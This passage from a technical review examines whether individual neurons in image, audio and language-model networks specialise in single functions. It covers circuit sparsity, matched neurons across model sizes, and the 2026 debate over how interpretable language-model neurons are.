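| Modernised layers | No | Changes intended to improve learning | Makes single units clearer |
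| Separate weights with smoothing | Yes | 7 to 9 points lower than convolutional | Gathers similar units |
| Competing modules | Yes | From about 2 points lower to about 1 point higher | Gathers, and may create |
| Sparse weights | No | Hidden by the relative measure | Creates |

The case for a design feature creating specialisation is strongest for sparsity. A sparsity score is calculated one weight at a time, so rearranging the weights within a layer wouldn't change it. Readability, which is judged one unit at a time, could improve without any change in how separate the network's functions are. Features may have moved from mixtures of units onto single units, much as separate tasks occupied groups of units in the softplus recurrent networks but directions that mixed units in the tanh ones. Removing matching subspaces from the old and new versions of InceptionV1 would test this.

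Competition is the hardest of these features to classify. The ordinary network's 3% may understate its specialisation, because the layer was cut into four consecutive blocks. If the network had four perfectly specialised groups of units scattered evenly over the layer, each block would contain some of every group, and knowing which block was most active would reveal almost nothing about the class. A fairer baseline would first sort the ordinary network's units into four groups by the classes they respond to, then repeat the information measure and the lesions on new images.

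## Specialised neurons in transformers

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. A language model has no such list, and each layer of a transformer adds to a shared set of numbers instead of replacing it. Anyone searching for specialised units in a transformer therefore has to decide where to look and what a unit might be selective for.

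### Neurons and the residual stream

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define the residual stream, a transformer's list of numbers for each token, as a running sum:

$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$

The residual stream starts as $r^{(0)}$, a list of numbers representing the token. Block *i* then adds the outputs of its attention layer, $a^{(i)}$, and its MLP layer, $m^{(i)}$. Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the experiments, has 32 blocks, so its final stream is the starting list plus 64 contributions. The model calculates its scores for the next token from that sum.

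A single coordinate of the residual stream is a poor unit of analysis because the coordinates have no special role in the architecture. We could rotate the stream, making each coordinate a mixture of the old ones, and adjust every layer's weights to undo the rotation when reading from the stream and reapply it when writing back. The model's predictions would stay exactly the same.

Changing the basis of an MLP's hidden layer usually changes what the network computes, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. A rectifier turns the inputs (3, −2) into (3, 0). If we replace the two inputs with their sum and difference, (1, 5), the rectifier changes neither, and converting back gives (3, −2) instead of (3, 0). This is a reason to expect features to line up with neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer hidden neurons than coordinates of the MLP layers' output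 to explain the same behaviour.

The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons add their outputs to the same 4,096 numbers. Linsefors expects features to share space there because the need for compression is much greater than in the MLP layers. But she argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Her expectation about the stream fits the earlier finding that syntax and meaning occupy separate subspaces of GPT-2 XL's stream but not separate coordinates.

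Neurons in most current language models have a more complicated activation than a rectified sum:

$h = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x) \times (u \cdot x)$

Here $x$ is the neuron's input, and $g$ and $u$ are two sets of weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones almost to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor can make the activation $h$ strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron adds $h$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. Researchers call each sign a pole and often describe the poles separately.

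### What replaces a class in text

In a language model, the closest equivalent to a class label is the next token, which the model is trained to predict. But Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 possible tokens, many of them fragments of words, and the same token can follow very different texts. Researchers therefore also look for neurons that respond to other features, such as a topic, a phrase or a style of writing. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

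A neuron can also be selective in what it adds to the residual stream, whatever activates it. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though it supplies the same name in both cases.

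Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian records how much a small change in each number at one point in a network would change each number at a later point. Researchers average Jacobians over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, which they use to turn activations into a list of related tokens. The readings contain errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average, and describe a version of the lens that mostly discards these gradients.

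### Image and audio transformers

*From Colors to Classes* found the same order of colours, textures and objects in vision transformers as in a ResNet50. Vision transformers therefore don't seem to detect objects in their first layer, although they could in principle, because attention lets that layer combine information from the whole image.

The study covered four transformers with the same 12-block design but different training. It labelled their units with CLIP-Dissect, a method that uses CLIP, a network that scores how well words fit images. CLIP-Dissect runs 113,305 images through each transformer, then labels each unit with whichever of 20,000 common English words best fits the images that activate it most.

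Early layers had fewer than 100 distinct labels, and late layers about twice as many. Many early units shared a label, although they were no harder to label than late ones. In the first layer of one transformer, 19 units were labelled "green", whereas a label in a late layer usually appeared only once or twice. Training also affected the labels. In CLIP's own image transformer, which learned from captions, about a quarter of the labelled units in late layers had labels for activities such as golf or cooking. When the researchers retrained three of the transformers to recognise blood cells, colour and texture labels became more common and object labels rarer.

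The comparison with ResNet50 is less certain than the finding about the order of the layers. The networks were trained on different image datasets, so the larger share of texture units in ResNet50's middle layers may not be due to its architecture. The study also includes only units whose label fits better than the layer's average, about 40% of each transformer layer, so it cannot show that some layers are more interpretable than others. Its "neurons" are the 768 outputs of each MLP layer, not the hidden neurons inside it. Repeating the labelling after a random rotation of these outputs, as Bau and colleagues did with AlexNet's units, would show how much the labels depend on those particular coordinates.

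*What Do Neurons Listen To?* does study hidden neurons, 36,864 of them, in an audio transformer that learned without labels by filling in hidden parts of recordings. For each neuron, the researchers calculated the share of clips in each class that gave it a positive activation, rescaled the shares to add up to 1, and took their entropy:

$-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$

One method for finding specialised neurons keeps the 1% or 2% with the lowest entropy, which are active mostly for a few classes. From these, it selects neurons that are active for a large share of the examples in a class.

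Across eight datasets, the network trained without labels had an average of 102 class-specific neurons per class, compared with 55 in a network of the same design trained on labelled sounds. It had such neurons for almost every class, while the network trained with labels had them for 87% of classes. The selection rule always keeps a fixed percentage of neurons, so some would pass even in an untrained network, but the study doesn't test one.

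Many of these neurons probably detect a property of the sound rather than the class. For example, the neurons for "train" overlapped more with those for "wind" than with those for trains in another dataset, perhaps because train recordings often contain wind noise.

Switching off neurons had mixed results. When the researchers switched off 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech, accuracy fell on both emotions and changed little on the others. Switching off 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. Switching off 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz improved accuracy on country and pop, while switching off 26 random neurons made no difference. The music neurons clearly affect the output, but a gain on two other genres doesn't show that they are necessary for recognising classical music or jazz.

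### Neurons that recur across models

If a neuron's function reflects something in the data rather than an accident of training, other models should develop a similar neuron. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* counts neurons that recur in this way in models of many sizes. For each pair of language models, the researchers ran about 10 million tokens of text through both and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. They kept a pair of neurons only if each was the other's closest match.

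The number of matched neurons, $R$, grew as a power of the average number of neurons in the two models, $N$:

$R = c\,N^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7

With $\alpha$ = 0.6, ten times as many neurons gives about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match falls to about 40% of its previous value. The pattern held for language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters and for vision models with up to 5 billion. Untrained models had few matches, and the number showed no trend with size, so the growth in matches isn't merely a result of having more neurons.

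The paper's explanation is that features compete for neurons. Rank the features by importance, and let the importance of feature *r* be proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1. Let $s_r$ measure how cleanly a single neuron carries the feature. The network then maximises

$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\,\log(1+s_r)$

while the total of all the $s_r$ stays within a budget proportional to $N$. The logarithm means that cleaning up a neuron brings less and less benefit. At the best allocation, spending slightly more on any of the features that get a share would bring the same benefit, which gives

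$s_r = (r_0/r)^{\beta} - 1$

for features ranked above a cut-off $r_0$, and 0 for the rest. The cut-off grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, so $\beta$ of about 1.7 would produce $\alpha$ = 0.6. Raising $r_0$ also raises $s_r$ for every feature already above the cut-off. The matched neurons should therefore become more selective in larger models, while the remaining neurons stay mixed.

To test this prediction in language models, the researchers compared each neuron's output vector with the vector for every token and calculated the excess kurtosis of the similarities, which is high when a neuron strongly favours a few tokens. The average score rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed near zero for the others. The researchers matched neurons by their activations but scored them by their output weights, so the matching method doesn't guarantee this result. However, the theory assumes that the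 network has more features than neurons, which Linsefors rejects for MLP layers and the power law doesn't establish.

In larger models, matched neurons also responded more to code and mathematics. One neuron in Pythia-6.9B is selective for JavaScript. The researchers ranked a collection of functions in several programming languages by this neuron's activation and selected from the top until they had as much text as there was JavaScript in the collection. The selection had an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines precision with the hit rate and equals 1 for a perfect selection. Random selection scored 0.06, and selection by an unmatched neuron that also activates on JavaScript scored 0.09.

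By this test, the JavaScript neuron is much closer to a class detector than AlexNet's monarch unit was. The test conditions were somewhat favourable, however, because the researchers knew how much JavaScript to select and everything else in the collection was also code.

### The dispute over language models

By 2023, many researchers had given up on studying networks neuron by neuron. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that it is, extending the case he had made with his retrained InceptionV1 to language models. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function.

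The argument that followed involves three claims: that only a few neurons matter for any one token, that each neuron has one function a person can describe, and that the model's output depends on those functions. Any of these could be true without the others. A neuron that is inactive on 99% of tokens might respond to twenty unrelated things on the other 1%. A neuron that responds to French has a clear function but is active throughout a French book. And, as in image classifiers, a neuron can respond selectively to one thing without affecting the output.

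### How many neurons a prediction needs

Tigges and colleagues at the company Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small networks (the experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them. For every token, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to about 2.06, typically lowering the probability of the correct token by about 6%.

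inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether this holds more widely. The study covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measures how many neurons each must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

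| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The number needed therefore grew roughly as the 0.84 power of the total, faster than the 0.5 to 0.7 power found for matched neurons, which recur across models. Matched neurons may make up a smaller share of the neurons a model uses as models get larger, but this is only suggestive because the models differ.

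Goodfire's own figure of 7.8% also rises, to about 18% of the active neurons, when the shared expert is included. Every token passes through this expert as well as the ones the router picks, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%. That is still a small minority, so the claim that most activations barely matter holds in this model, though it is weaker for the dense models. Even with a falling share, someone explaining one token still has to read 286,000 neurons.

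### Whether a neuron has one job

Cammarata's 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, in which about another 7% of the poles had two related jobs and he and his colleagues did not yet understand 2% to 4%. Older estimates were far lower; by his account, a 2023 project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since, so the gap doesn't measure how much more interpretable neurons themselves have become.

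Whether a neuron counts as specialised depends on how broadly we define a single function. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this growth recursive generalisation and treats the result as one function with offshoots, but by a strict test the neuron would be polysemantic.

Cammarata's reading has a weakness: with enough intermediate steps, someone could connect almost any two things. Copies of the model saved at different points in training can help test it, because a real offshoot should appear after the branch it grew from. Cammarata says this pattern holds wherever he has looked. He also warns that including weaker activations brings in more related things. His "Trump neuron", for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump.

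Tigges and colleagues instead define a neuron's jobs by function. They trace which earlier components drive a neuron each time it fires and which later ones use its output, then group similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

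AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy comparison, because even a description as vague as "American places" would separate most Colorado passages from random ones. The near misses that DeepTech深科技 describes are a harder test. The agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. These passages are the language-model counterpart of synthesised preferred inputs.

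Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once about 1% of the time or less in the cases they sampled. This is little evidence about what activates the neuron. A neuron always adds the same vector, apart from its size and sign, so unrelated inputs can all make it add that vector, as with the two Johns.

The finding is therefore compatible with the seemingly contradictory result in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that even neurons strongly associated with one concept consistently respond to others. The paper also finds that different concepts tend to produce different ranges of activation, with little overlap. For example, a neuron might average 2 for one concept and 5 for another. Later layers could in principle use this difference. If they do, a list of the tokens favoured by the neuron's output vector would miss part of what the neuron contributes.

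The matched neurons are harder to reconcile with the 90% figure. In Pythia, the unmatched majority had kurtosis scores near zero, so on average their outputs did not favour a few tokens. Some of them may have clear functions that don't correspond to tokens, such as tracking whether a sentence is a question. Pythia is also an older design than Qwen3. Scoring the same neurons with both methods would show whether the two results conflict.

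In a mixture-of-experts model, the router could make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends mostly code to one expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to prefer code. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. This check has not yet been run on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives.

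The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on nonsense, on attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Researchers want to understand models partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour, and a description that works on ordinary passages may fail on these. testingthewaters also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

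### Whether the output depends on the jobs

Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They estimated each neuron's effect on the choice, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and set the others to their average activations. The kept set is called a circuit. Its faithfulness is

$\dfrac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{none})}$

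where *m* is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, and "none" means that every neuron has its average activation. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with none and 3.6 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, removing the circuit and keeping everything else, which should bring the preference down to the level of "none".

A circuit of about 200 neurons performed almost perfectly on both tests, counting a neuron twice if the circuit used it at two positions in the sentence. This matches the results researchers got with features from sparse autoencoders, extra networks that many had adopted because they thought neurons could not be interpreted.

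A second experiment used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons for this question and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

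Surprisingly, changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions about state capitals. Choosing 23 neurons by hand tends to make the explanation look simpler than it is, but this neuron's effect across the full set of questions doesn't depend on that choice.

The neurons for "Dallas" were not specific to that city. One responded mainly to Houston and another to various places in Texas. Similarly, one of the "say Austin" neurons favoured words ending in "un". The model seems to identify the city by combining several neurons that are each loosely related to it. Shone and Dunlap found the same for facts in general. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts.

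Tigges and colleagues tested whether their descriptions of neurons capture the neurons' effects. They removed a neuron, then used its description to simulate its strong activations token by token. The simulation repaired 73% of the damage that this method could have repaired. Shone and Dunlap found that adding neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. In their study, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

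Two hundred neurons can be enough for a verb, while a large model needs over 100,000 for a token, because the two tests differ. The verb test measures only the preference between two forms of one word, and it keeps the other neurons at their average activations. The sparsity test sets the other neurons to zero and measures the probability of the correct token among all possible tokens. Predicting that the next word is a verb at all requires much more information than choosing the verb's form. The small circuits show that neurons can explain a narrow choice, much as lesions to 0.1% of neurons can impair one domain of reasoning, but they don't show that 200 neurons explain a sentence.

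### The critics

Three researchers objected soon after Cammarata's essay appeared. Their criticisms became public mainly through MIT Technology Review, whose coverage *Media Monitor* (2026) paraphrases. Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch and said that it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*.

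Potts's complaint about evidence is somewhat weaker now, because he made it weeks before Goodfire and Anthropic published their measurements. He also isn't opposed to studying neurons. Arora and colleagues thank him for feedback on an earlier version of their paper.

Hilton's objection doesn't depend on the missing data. His figure of 0.01% and Cammarata's figure of 90% can both be right, because labelling a neuron is much easier than explaining how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Even the Dallas question involved 257 influential neurons, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

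Cammarata has replied that the news is limited and not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Combinations mattered a great deal in the tanh recurrent networks, because a perfect description of each unit would not have revealed the separate functions.
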